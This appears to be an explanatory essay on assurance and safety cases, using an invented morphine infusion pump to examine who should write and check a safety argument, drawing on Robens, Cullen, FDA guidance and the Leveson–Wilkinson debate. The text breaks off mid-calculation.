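# Who writes and who checks an assurance case: manufacturers' safety arguments and independent certification

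## What is an assurance case, and who writes, checks and accepts it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Companies and public bodies write assurance cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and some medical devices. Usually the organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and someone outside it (an assessor, a certifying body or a regulator) decides whether the argument is good enough. Developers of AI systems have begun to write similar safety arguments, so the question of who should check them now arises for AI too.

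The usual formal definition comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for systems and software. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a guide from the UK's professional network for safety-critical systems, reproduces it. An assurance case is a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim and contains the argument, the evidence and the assumptions on which the claim rests. It may be a paper report or a model inside a software tool. For a large system, the case can contain so much material that it also has a summary, called the assurance case report.

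*Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for pump makers and its own staff, describes what the agency wants a safety case to contain for an infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. It defines a claim as a statement about a property of the system or some part of it. Evidence is information that supports the claim, including test data, analysis, research conclusions, established facts and expert opinion. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and should also address how confident anyone can be that it is enough.

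Rushby (2015) argues in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the written argument is the new part of an assurance case, since claims and evidence are much older. The committees that write conventional standards generally specify what evidence to produce without giving their reasons for requiring it. An assurance case states the reasoning in layers. Each step justifies one claim from evidence or from smaller claims, which are justified in the same way until only evidence is left. Nobody can test every path through even a moderately sized program, or foresee every hospital ward where a pump will be used, so the argument is normally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it.

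### An invented pump

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a pump that gives morphine to adults on hospital wards. A nurse programmes an hourly dose, and the patient can press a button for a small extra dose. The top claim is that the risk of a harmful overdose is acceptably low when ward staff use the pump on adults as its labelling describes. Four sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
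|---|---|
| The mechanism delivers the programmed rate to within 5 per cent. | Bench measurements at the lowest, a middle and the highest rate, with changes in temperature, in the thickness of the fluid and in the height of the pump above the patient |
| The software carries out the nurse's programme and never exceeds it. | Static analysis of all the code (automated inspection without running it); tests of the timer that halts the pump if the software hangs; a list of known bugs, with the reason why each is harmless |
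| Nurses enter the dose they intend, or the pump refuses a dangerous one. | A study in which ward nurses programme the pump in realistic conditions; tests of the built-in dose limits |
| If the drug starts to run freely, the pump closes the line and sounds an alarm before the patient receives a harmful amount. | Tests with broken valves and damaged tubing; measurements of the alarm against ward noise |

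The case also records the assumption that the hospital's pharmacy supplies morphine at 1 milligram per millilitre, the concentration in the pump's memory. The numbers are made up, but the kinds of evidence are largely those FDA asks for.

The argument linking the table to the top claim is roughly that any overdose must be caused by the mechanism, the software, the programming or an uncontrolled flow, and that the manufacturer has dealt with each of these, so the remaining risk is acceptably low. This works only if the list of causes is complete, and it is not. A patient who presses the button twenty times in an hour can take an overdose from a pump that is accurate, follows its program, has sensible settings and never leaks. All four sub-claims are then true, but the top claim does not follow from them. FDA lists an excess of such requests among the hazards that a pump maker should consider.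 For the general problem, it recommends a separate argument, which engineers often call a confidence case, to show that the hazard analysis is complete. The manufacturer could fix this particular gap by adding a fifth sub-claim, that the pump does not respond to the button for a set time after each extra dose, and supporting it with tests.

A wrong assumption about the pharmacy can do as much damage. Suppose a nurse programmes 2 milligrams an hour and the pump, set for a solution of 1 milligram per millilitre, delivers 2 millilitres an hour. If the pharmacy has switched to 5 milligrams per millilitre and nobody has updated the pump, the patient receives 10 milligrams an hour, even though every test result in the table is still correct. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group makes the same point with a hypothetical insulin pump, whose safety argument may no longer hold if a hospital uses the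 pump in a way its designers had not planned. Writing the assumption down lets the manufacturer put it in the instructions and the hospital check it.

### From the manufacturer's draft to the regulator's decision

The manufacturer writes the case, ideally while it is still designing the pump, because a gap found in a finished design is expensive to fix. Its own engineers then review the draft, and its managers decide whether to accept it. At this stage the manufacturer is legally the duty holder, which is the term several industries use for the accountable person or organisation. It remains so even if a consultant drafts every page. In other industries the duty holder, and so the author, may be the operator. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cite Australia's offshore petroleum rules, under which the operator of a facility must submit the safety case and may not build or run the facility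 without one in force.

Next, an assessor examines the case by following its reasoning, checking the evidence and looking for gaps. The assessor may work for a consultancy, the customer, a certifying body or the regulator. For a pump to be sold in the US, the regulator's own reviewers examine the case, so the same agency does the examination and makes the decision. An outside assessor is responsible for giving a competent and honest opinion, but the manufacturer remains responsible for making the pump safe. How far an injured patient could sue the assessor depends on national law and the assessor's contract.

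Someone with the authority to do so then accepts or rejects the assurance case. FDA reviews most infusion pumps under the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market and raises no different questions of safety. The agency recommends a safety case as the framework for showing this. Manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the statute, although Rushby describes the recommendation as a legal requirement. FDA can inspect the factory before it decides, and it can withhold clearance because of what the inspectors find. British gas law goes further and forbids a company to convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has formally accepted its safety case.

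FDA published draft guidance in April 2010, after a steep rise since 2003 in infusion pump recalls of the most serious class. Four months later, *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (Medtech Insight, 2010) reported that an official in the agency's device centre had found the first American cases inadequate. When FDA issued the final version, it described safety cases in the Federal Register (2014) as one method of making pumps safer. The final guidance includes advice that FDA attributes to its experience of reviewing cases, such as talking to the agency early and adding an executive summary if the manufacturer has invented its own format.

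The manufacturer remains legally responsible for the pump after the regulator accepts its case. Once the pump is on sale, US rules require the manufacturer to report to FDA whenever it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. It must also investigate each of these events. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. The regulator is responsible for deciding lawfully and within its powers, not for the pump itself. Its reviewers also use reports from pumps in service to check whether the arguments in safety cases are sound, and the manufacturer should keep revising its case for as long as the pump is in use.

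### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives standard terms for a checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product. The pump maker's internal review is first-party, and so is a review by an outside consultant if the maker hires the consultant and controls the work. A second-party check comes from somebody with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital group that tests pumps before buying them. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

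ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as examples of second parties, because these regulators represent the interests of users, although in ordinary speech a regulator's check is third-party. The labels describe whose interest the checker has, not how much power it has. A third-party firm may be unable to stop a sale that a regulator could forbid. A checker can also be independent, meaning free from another organisation's control, without being impartial, meaning objective about the outcome.

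A manufacturer's statement that its product meets the requirements is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. ISO/IEC add that neither is by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a checking body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For example, an accreditor may approve the laboratory that measures the pump's flow rate without seeing the pump.

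### Rules that fix the means and rules that fix the result

The checker's job depends on how the regulator has written the rules. Prescriptive regulation states what the manufacturer must build, test or do. In Rushby's example from mining, the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England in 1862 and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam, which an inspector can enforce by counting them. An equivalent rule for the morphine pump would require every pump to have a certain type of valve in the line.

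Goal-based regulation sets a required result and leaves the manufacturer to show how it has achieved it. For example, a manufacturer may have to show that the risk of overdose is acceptably low, but can choose any design that achieves this. In Britain this approach owes much to the Robens Report of 1972, from a government committee on health and safety law, which argued that regulations should set goals and that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. An inspector cannot enforce a goal by counting things, so somebody has to read the manufacturer's demonstration and judge it.

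Most regimes mix the two. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software but leaves developers considerable freedom in how to meet them. In its guidance, FDA lets pump makers choose the format of their safety case and much of the reasoning in it, but also asks them for static analysis of all the pump's software.

### Product, process and argument

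A checker can examine the pump itself, how the company designs and makes it, or the argument that it is safe. The ISO/IEC vocabulary covers all three, since the object of a check may be a product, a process or a claim. People often talk as though these checks were equivalent ("it's certified"), but accidents have happened where a check of one did not cover the others.

If a laboratory tests ten pumps and every one delivers the programmed rate, the result holds for those ten pumps in those conditions. If they were prototypes, somebody has to show that the production model is close enough, so FDA asks manufacturers to justify any use of prototypes in their tests. The result may also not hold for next year's pumps if they contain a cheaper valve. A flow test will not reveal a confusing keypad or a change of concentration in the pharmacy, either of which can kill a patient even when the pump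 works exactly to specification.

A process check, such as an inspection of the manufacturer's quality system, examines procedures and records to see whether the company investigates complaints, controls design changes and trains its staff. It gives some reason to expect the thousandth pump to resemble the first, but much less reason to think the first was safe. A factory can follow every procedure and still turn out thousands of identical pumps with no limit on the patient's button. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group similarly writes that conformance to a standard is never sufficient on its own to make a compelling assurance argument, partly because a company can meet the letter of a standard and miss its intent.

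A good assessor who checks the argument would notice the missing limit on the button. But an assessor who only reads documents can establish only that the conclusion follows from what they contain. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when the premises are also true. Assurance arguments are mostly inductive and so seldom strictly valid, but the distinction still applies. The reasoning about the morphine pump could be flawless even if the flow measurements were fraudulent, or if the design in the file was not the one on the production line. A safe pump can also come with a poor argument. The inadequate cases of 2010 gave the regulator no good reason to believe that the pumps were safe, but they are not evidence that the pumps were dangerous.

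FDA can check all three, since it receives the test data and the safety case and can inspect the factory. The check on the argument probably depends most on who does it. An aviation committee spent more than five years on DO-178C, and a whole industry now applies it, but a safety case for one new product may have no readers outside the company except staff at the regulator or certifying body. Rushby, who broadly favours assurance cases, names this as his largest concern about them. He thinks that even if those readers are diligent, there may be too few of them to overcome the human tendency to look for evidence that confirms a conclusion already proposed.

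## Why is the manufacturer asked to write the argument, and who else could?

People who want the manufacturer to write the safety argument usually rely on four premises:

1. The manufacturer knows the design better than anyone outside the company.
2. Writing the argument makes the manufacturer look for hazards while it can still change the design.
3. Whoever creates a risk should control it, and should show that it has done so.
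4. Fixed rules fall behind new technology, so somebody has to argue afresh that each new design is safe.

The premises about responsibility and outdated rules come mostly from two British inquiries, the Robens report of 1972 on safety at work and Lord Cullen's report of 1990 on the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform. Robens wrote mainly about employers and Cullen about companies that run oil platforms, rather than about manufacturers, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to a company that sells infusion pumps to hospitals or one that develops AI systems.

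### Robens: too much law

In May 1970 the government appointed Lord Robens, then head of the nationalised coal industry, to chair a review of safety law. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and about half a million were being injured. In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), Robens and his six colleagues complained first that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes had accumulated nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, and some were long out of date. One set from 1921 governed a lead-making process that industry no longer used. According to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*, the committee found that factory regulations had recently taken five years on average to go from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen.

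Those figures show that British ministries were slow in the 1960s. They are weaker evidence about fixed rules in general, because an engineering body that writes its own standards might revise them faster.

The committee also doubted that more rules would prevent many accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents in that time, only 50 clearly involved a breach of regulations. The inspectors thought extra regulations would not have helped, since most of the accidents had to do with habits of work, untidy sites and human error. A written safety argument would not obviously have helped either, and the committee did not propose one. It wanted sites to be better managed and workers to be more involved.

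Its central claim was that primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". The committee thought that the mass of detailed law had taught people to see safety as the job of outside inspectors, and that inspectors could never visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough to justify this attitude. It therefore wanted the state to set a framework within which industry would regulate itself.

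This part of the report was controversial from the start. The trade press article *Lesson in safety* (HSM, 2022) recalls that the author Patrick Kinnersly accused the committee of peddling a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone pulled together. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin thought the committee's account of rules and enforcement was distorted. The critics have a point about the evidence. The committee said it had often met people who saw safety primarily as a matter of detailed rules imposed from outside, but this cannot show that the rules caused the attitude.

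Robens's reasoning supports manufacturers as authors only if people also take a responsibility more seriously when they have to explain in writing how they have met it. Otherwise a consultant could write the argument, since the company would still be responsible for the risk. The assumption seems plausible, but nothing in the committee's accident figures tests it.

### Cullen: a safety case for every platform

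On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry that made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990).

The energy secretary summarised the findings on Piper Alpha for Parliament (Hansard, 1990). His department had inspected the platform regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental for some of them. But senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and Cullen felt that the inspection system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. An inspector could get a particular fault fixed without anyone asking whether the company knew what could destroy the platform.

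Cullen's first recommendation, which Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote, was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Britain already demanded something similar from the most hazardous plants onshore. Hansard (1991) sets out what an offshore case had to demonstrate:

- The company had an adequate system for managing safety.
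- It had identified the major hazards and controlled the risks to people on board.
- In a major emergency, workers would have a temporary safe refuge and a means of full evacuation, escape and rescue.

Cullen also recommended moving offshore regulation to a separate division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, and operators had finished implementing them by November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Under the 2005 version, the operator or owner still prepares the case and submits it to HSE for acceptance (HSE, *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*).

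Cullen wanted the main offshore regulations rewritten as goals, with more room to fit safety systems to each site, but he accepted that some regulations would have to keep prescribing detailed measures. Mansfield (1992) expected the new goal-setting rules to supplement the old ones. The safety case itself had a prescriptive core. An operator had to provide a refuge, but could choose how to design it and had to argue that it would work. Engineers sometimes remember Cullen as having abolished prescription. *The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, a conference paper from BP, describes his report as recommending a change from prescriptive legislation to goal setting.

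Cullen gave the job of writing the safety case to the company that ran the platform, trained its crew and maintained its equipment. One company does all of this on an oil platform, so it has most of the knowledge a safety case needs. With a medical device, the manufacturer has some of that knowledge and the hospital has the rest.

### What the author knows, and when

The designers of the morphine pump described earlier know why they chose a particular delay after each press of the patient's button, and which software bugs they decided not to fix. An outside author would have to learn this from them. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports a similar argument for letting aircraft companies' own employees do much of the US regulator's checking, which is that these employees can know their companies' systems better than external reviewers can.

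This is a good reason to give the author access to the designers, but a consultant working in the design office would have that access too. The company's engineers learn from writing the argument, which is a stronger reason to keep the work inside the company. It is also partly why the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, advised writing safety cases in-house.

The best evidence that manufacturers learn something useful from writing the argument comes from a nuclear plant. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) retells what happened when British Nuclear Fuels designed its Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield. The designers finished a firm proposal before passing it to the company's safety department, which found hazards so serious that it could not write a convincing case. The company paid for an expensive redesign but again left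 the safety case until the end, and the safety department found different problems. On the third redesign, the company finally included the safety case in the design requirements and got an acceptable plant.

Kelly describes two other problems with starting late. Authors who have to defend a finished design rely more on estimates that a failure is improbable, whereas starting earlier might have let them add a feature that prevents it. They also lose track of why the designers made certain decisions, because nobody wrote the reasons down at the time. In response, British defence standards have called for several versions of the case, beginning with an outline before detailed design.

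The Sellafield story is better evidence for writing the argument early than for having the manufacturer write it. The company wrote the argument all three times, and the first two attempts failed because its safety staff saw the design too late. An outside author with the power to send drawings back might have done as well. Sellafield is also a single example, and Kelly remarks that few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures.

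Many companies apparently still start their safety cases late. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins lists among the weaknesses of current practice after-the-fact assurance, safety cases written as a paperwork exercise, and confirmation bias, which is the author's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* (2020) that supporters have justified the use of safety cases by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments. One such argument is that manufacturers find hazards by writing the safety case. This is probably true of companies that start early and take the work seriously, but it is unclear how many do.

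### Hundreds of one-off cases

Tom Maibaum, Alan Wassyng, Mark Lawford and Hans Bherer, software engineers who presented their objection from McMaster University in Canada, think that manufacturers' freedom to design their own arguments makes the certifier's job nearly impossible. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), they reason roughly as follows:

1. If each producer supplies both the evidence and the argument, the certifier cannot expect the same type of either from one case to the next.
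2. People become expert at judging something by seeing many comparable examples.
3. So certifiers have little chance to build the expertise they need, and their decisions become unpredictable and unreliable.

Maibaum and colleagues contrast this with civil engineering. The Canadian code for concrete buildings specifies how to calculate the bending force on a footing and which simplifying assumptions are acceptable. It also requires the concrete in a thin shell to have a specified strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can check these things during and after construction. The code is conservative and restricts the designer, but it also protects the public from less able engineers. The engineering historian Walter Vincenti called work by established methods "normal design" and work in which some part of those methods is missing "radical design". Maibaum and colleagues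 use his distinction to accuse software engineers of treating every product as radical, and they think safety cases encourage the habit.

They also answer the arguments from Robens and Cullen. They say that prescriptive rules need not be static and that engineering codes get frequent, orderly updates. They grant that a company might come to see safety as the regulator's job, but reply that every branch of engineering with prescriptive rules faces this danger and that it does not seem to have been a real problem. They find it strange that advocates of safety cases prefer arguments that favour creativity and progress over safety.

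The first two steps of their objection seem right, but the third depends on how different the cases really are.

A reviewer who reads thirty arguments about infusion pumps sees the same hazards repeatedly, whatever order the manufacturers put them in. Someone who reads a pump case one month and a pacemaker case the next gets much less practice with each device's hazards.

The comparison with concrete also has a limit. A code can prescribe 20 megapascals because engineers have tested concrete for generations and know how it behaves. In software, by Maibaum and colleagues' own account, most standards rest on anecdote and there are very few accepted measures of a product's quality. A committee that wrote an equally precise code for a new kind of software would have to guess many of the numbers. Maibaum and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for mature products, where certifiers have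 enough evidence to set precise requirements.

### Prescriptive standards: an argument by committee

Rushby sees less difference between a standard and a safety case than this dispute suggests. He thinks the professionals who write a standard in effect construct a generic safety case for a class of systems. They argue about what could go wrong and what evidence would rule it out, then publish the list of evidence without the argument. The debate behind a standard, and the skills people develop around it, may give it stronger collective support than a single safety case can have.

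His example is DO-178B, the predecessor of the current aircraft software guidelines. When he wrote, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. He credits this record to careful accident investigation and open committee meetings, but also to features of the industry that a standard cannot create. Airliners resemble one another, new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, and a few experienced companies build most of their systems. He doubts that one standard would work as well for medical devices, because they vary so much. DO-178B dates from 1992 and its successor from 2012, so engineering bodies can be as slow to update their rules as the ministries Robens criticised.

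A standard draws on knowledge from many companies' past products. The manufacturer is responsible for complying, but it may not have to show that compliance makes this particular product safe. The reasons behind the rules also tend to get lost. Under DO-178B, tests of the most critical software must meet a demanding measure of how thoroughly they exercise the branches in the code. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but because engineers must derive the tests from the written requirements, the rule also forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A company that proposed another method of thorough testing could miss both benefits without anyone noticing.

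Product tests can have gaps of the same kind. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, who favour such tests, describe two in *On Software Certification* (2010) that measure how easily a baby walker tips over. Any laboratory can repeat them and compare walkers. Neither test would reveal whether a baby could roll down an unprotected staircase, so tests with moving walkers were added to the standard. Canada eventually banned baby walkers.

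### Templates agreed in advance

A template is a compromise between a standard and a free-form case. Experts agree on the claims, the structure of the argument and the acceptable kinds of evidence before a manufacturer designs its product, and the manufacturer then supplies the evidence. A template for morphine pumps would include a claim about the patient's button, so no manufacturer could forget it. Reviewers could also compare that part of the argument across every pump on the market.

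FDA's infusion pump guidance specifies a list of hazards but not the form of the argument. The agency's reviewers can therefore check each case against the same hazards, but may still have to figure out how an unfamiliar argument works. The guidance is only a recommendation, but manufacturers may well treat any form a regulator prefers as compulsory.

Wassyng and colleagues give an example of how agreement in advance can help. In 1988 the Canadian regulator was struggling to decide whether to license the Darlington nuclear power station, which had the country's first software-controlled shutdown system. On the advice of the software engineer David Parnas, it demanded mathematical proofs that the software was correct. The utility delivered more than twenty large binders and got its licence, but the regulator also ordered it to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain. For the redesign,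 the utility and the state reactor company first wrote a detailed engineering standard, and the utility asked the regulator to comment ahead of time on the documents it would submit. The second licensing process went very smoothly. Some of the improvement must have come from the utility and the regulator having been through the process once before.

With a template, experts supply the general knowledge and the manufacturer adds the details of its product. The manufacturer should remain responsible for showing that the template fits. The danger is that manufacturers will fill in the template and stop looking for hazards, in which case they may all miss any hazard the experts overlooked. Maibaum and colleagues worry instead that templates, though they may help certifiers, probably won't help them enough.

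### A case written by the operator

Medical device makers know little about what happens to their products after the sale. Sujan, Koornneef and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases for Medical Devices and Health IT*, point out that apart from issuing instructions, the maker of a common device has little influence on how hospitals use it. It doesn't control staff training or maintenance, and it usually lacks detailed information about the ward or the other equipment on the hospital's network. Only the hospital, for instance, could know that its pharmacy had switched to a stronger morphine solution. Yet until shortly before they wrote, the international standards left the manufacturer to decide which risks were acceptable.

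A hospital could write the case, as oil companies do for their platforms, but it did not design the pump and cannot alter its software. Sujan and colleagues found that in Europe, commercial confidentiality kept the manufacturer's risk file from clinicians as well as the public. They also found little awareness of safety cases in healthcare. If every hospital wrote a full case for every device, most would have to reconstruct, with worse information, an argument the manufacturer could have written once.

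Two arrangements instead divide the work between the manufacturer and the healthcare provider. IEC 80001-1, a 2010 international standard for medical devices on IT networks, makes the provider responsible for managing the network's risks and requires manufacturers to give it the information it needs. England's National Health Service went further for health IT in 2009. Its pair of standards requires both the manufacturer and the provider to write a clinical safety case. The manufacturer can then argue that the product is safe under stated conditions, and the provider can argue that its wards meet them. This makes each responsible for the part it controls, but it costs more, and a hazard can still be left out of both cases if each author assumes that the other has dealt with it.

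*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reported growing interest in healthcare in using safety cases for devices and IT. A safety case written by the operator is most useful where training, maintenance or connections to other equipment cause much of the danger, and adds little for a sealed device that behaves the same way everywhere.

### A case written by the regulator

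A regulator sees products from every manufacturer, along with reports of how they fail, so it may know more than any single company about what goes wrong with pumps in general. But it knows much less about a new pump submitted for review. To write the case, it would have to question the designers at length, and it would need enough engineers to do this for every product it regulates.

A regulator that wrote the argument and then accepted it would also be judging its own work, and nobody outside the regulator would have checked the reasoning. After an accident, the manufacturer could say that it had built what the regulator had declared safe. The law could still hold the manufacturer responsible, but this response would show the attitude that worried Robens in its most extreme form.

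Regulators already write parts of the argument. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a high-level safety argument expressed by a third party, since whoever imposes them believes that a system that meets them will be safer. When Cullen insisted on a refuge, he decided one step of every operator's argument and left the operator to find the evidence for it. A regulator can do the same for pumps by requiring a limit on the patient's button and leaving the manufacturer to show that its limit works.

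## Does the manufacturer's interest distort the argument?

A company that writes the safety argument for its own product usually also wants to sell the product. This interest can spoil the argument in at least three ways:

- Confirmation bias: the engineers honestly believe the product is safe and explain away signs that it isn't.
- Selective disclosure: someone at the company knows of unfavourable evidence and leaves it out.
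- Writing to satisfy the reviewer: the authors work out what the reviewer will accept and supply that, whether or not it has much to do with safety.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. Teaching engineers about bias, for example, won't stop a company from hiding a bad test result.

### One claim, spoiled three ways

One claim about the morphine pump was that nurses enter the dose they intend, or the pump rejects a dangerous one. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the manufacturer asks 40 nurses to programme the pump ten times each and reports that the pump accepted no dangerous dose in 400 entries. It also reports that the pump rejects any rate above 12 milligrams an hour, a limit the manufacturer set high because some cancer patients need a lot of morphine.

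Confirmation bias could produce this report as follows. Two nurses typed 10 instead of 1.0, and the pump accepted both entries. The engineers had worked on the keypad for two years and found it perfectly clear, so they concluded that the nurses needed more training. They trained the nurses, had them repeat the entries and counted only the repeats. They would probably have kept a correct entry from a nurse with equally little training. An outsider can detect this if the report mentions the repeats, as honest authors often will because they see nothing to hide. Something the engineers never thought of is harder to detect. If they ran the study in a quiet meeting room, the report may contain no visible mistake, but a reader who has worked on a ward might ask what happens when somebody interrupts the nurse.

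In a case of selective disclosure, the company has already run a study in which it did interrupt the nurses, and five dangerous doses got through in 200 entries. It files those results away, runs the study again in the meeting room and reports only the second study. Nobody could detect this from the document alone, because every sentence in it is true. An outsider would need the company's test records, a list of planned studies written before the results came in, or a conversation with someone who was there.

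A manufacturer that writes its safety argument to satisfy the reviewer may still complete the study and report it honestly. But it ran the study because the previous reviewer had asked for one, copied the study's design from a case the regulator had already accepted, and never expected the result to change the pump. Boilerplate text or the lack of any resulting design change may reveal this, but a skilfully written argument of this kind is hard to tell from a sincere one. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. Its example is the safety case for the Nimrod, the British military aircraft.

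### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. Her main complaint is that setting out to make this argument encourages confirmation bias. Hawkins notes that the pressure to show that the system is safe grows if the case is written after the design is finished.

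Leveson (2013), in *Measurement + Control* on an engineers' mailing list, argues that the goal of safety engineering is to design safe systems, and that trying to show afterwards that a system is safe is at best an add-on. She wants engineers to do the hazard analysis themselves as they design, and she defends the rigorous procedures that many American industries already require. In *NYTimes*, a thread on the same list about a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) argues that required procedures avoid confirmation bias because a company that must follow a specified process doesn't choose what information to give the regulator and can't simply fail to consider negative evidence.

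This is partly right. If a standard required every pump maker to interrupt the nurses during testing and count every wrong entry, the manufacturer could not have used the quiet room or discarded the two bad entries. But somebody would have had to know in advance that interruptions matter. If the standard required only "a usability study", the engineers could comply fully and still attribute the wrong entries to the nurses' training. A company willing to hide a study could do so under either system.

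Les Chambers, an engineer on the list, objected similarly that any regime is open to confirmation bias if the developer provides the evidence, because "facts can be selective". He asked Leveson for a real case in which prescriptive rules had reduced the bias, but she referred him to her paper and left the discussion. The two systems also overlapped in his own work. He had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway in Asia, under standards that prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case. His safety case set out what the team had planned to do, what it had done and the evidence for this. Leveson replied that everyone writes a final report of that kind, and that she was objecting to an argument in which the company decides for itself how to reach the goal.

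Other engineers doubted that the bias has much to do with safety cases. A logic teacher in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argued that assessors read the same documents whether or not anyone calls them a safety case, so any psychological effect should be the same. This may be true of assessors, but Leveson worries mostly about authors. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted that the author sets out to argue that the system is safe, but asked whether that counts as confirmation bias, since nobody would start without expecting to succeed. That expectation seems harmless until it changes how the author treats a bad result.

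Leveson also objects that American regulators would struggle to find people who can evaluate any argument a company might send them, and that the government would not pay for enough of them. She also came to think that some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape the existing procedures and save money on hazard analysis. She formed this view after her paper appeared, when government employees, company lawyers and engineers began to call her, and she was careful to call it her personal experience.

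Her most contentious claim is that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates".

### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, answered Leveson in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He says that she gives no source for the accident claim and that the published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support it. Wilkinson had worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, partly on developing the safety case regime, and later led the design of Australia's offshore regulator. He was therefore defending arrangements he had helped to build, which is relevant in a dispute about confirmation bias.

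He is right that the claim needs a source, but his own data can't show that safety cases helped, as he more or less admits. The HSE figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't be used to compare safety before and after. He adds that ordinary injury statistics are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and that disasters are too rare to provide much data. Leveson wrote in 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating safety is "dicey at best". The same caution seems to apply to her sentence about offshore oil.

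Both also use examples from industries that suit their argument. Leveson points out that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has an outstanding record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs the submarines and that they come in only a few classes, whereas many companies run offshore installations, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He thinks the submarines' lack of variety makes prescriptive rules possible for them. This fits the earlier conclusion that precise standards work best for mature products that resemble one another.

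Wilkinson says Leveson makes important points about bias. His remedy is a regulator that rigorously challenges the case. He says Britain's and Australia's regulators have been of somewhat higher quality, status and pay than America's, at least in the past. He also considers most of her recommendations sensible but says mature regimes have already adopted them.

A strong regulator could correct much honest bias. One who asked why two nurses had repeated their entries would soon learn about the keypad. But Wilkinson doesn't explain how a regulator would find a study that the company never mentioned, or what a country should do if it can't hire enough good reviewers, a problem Leveson raised about the US. Hiring a commercial assessor instead may add a new bias if the manufacturer pays the bill. Leveson doesn't make clear how a required process would stop engineers from misreading its results,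 or what the process should be for a product so new that nobody knows its hazards.

### Searching for reasons to be wrong

Case authors can also do some of the challenging. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) agree that competent outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers typically look at the case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case author to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence) and to record the search in the case, much as safety engineers already keep a hazard log.

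An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence isn't good enough to support the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The author has to answer each one, either by showing on closer analysis that it isn't a problem or by changing the system or the argument. Some doubt will always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this if the author has examined the remaining doubts and decided that they would not change the conclusion.

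They also ask the author to compare each claim with its counterclaim, which is simply its negation. Evidence is useful only if it helps to tell the two apart. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. A result near 1 means strong support, a result near zero means that the evidence is almost worthless, and a negative result means that it counts against the claim.

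To try this on the pump, the claim has to be more precise. Let it be that a dangerous dose gets past the pump in no more than 1 in 10,000 entries. The evidence is the 400 entries with no dangerous dose. If each entry carries the same independent risk, the chance of such a clean result is:

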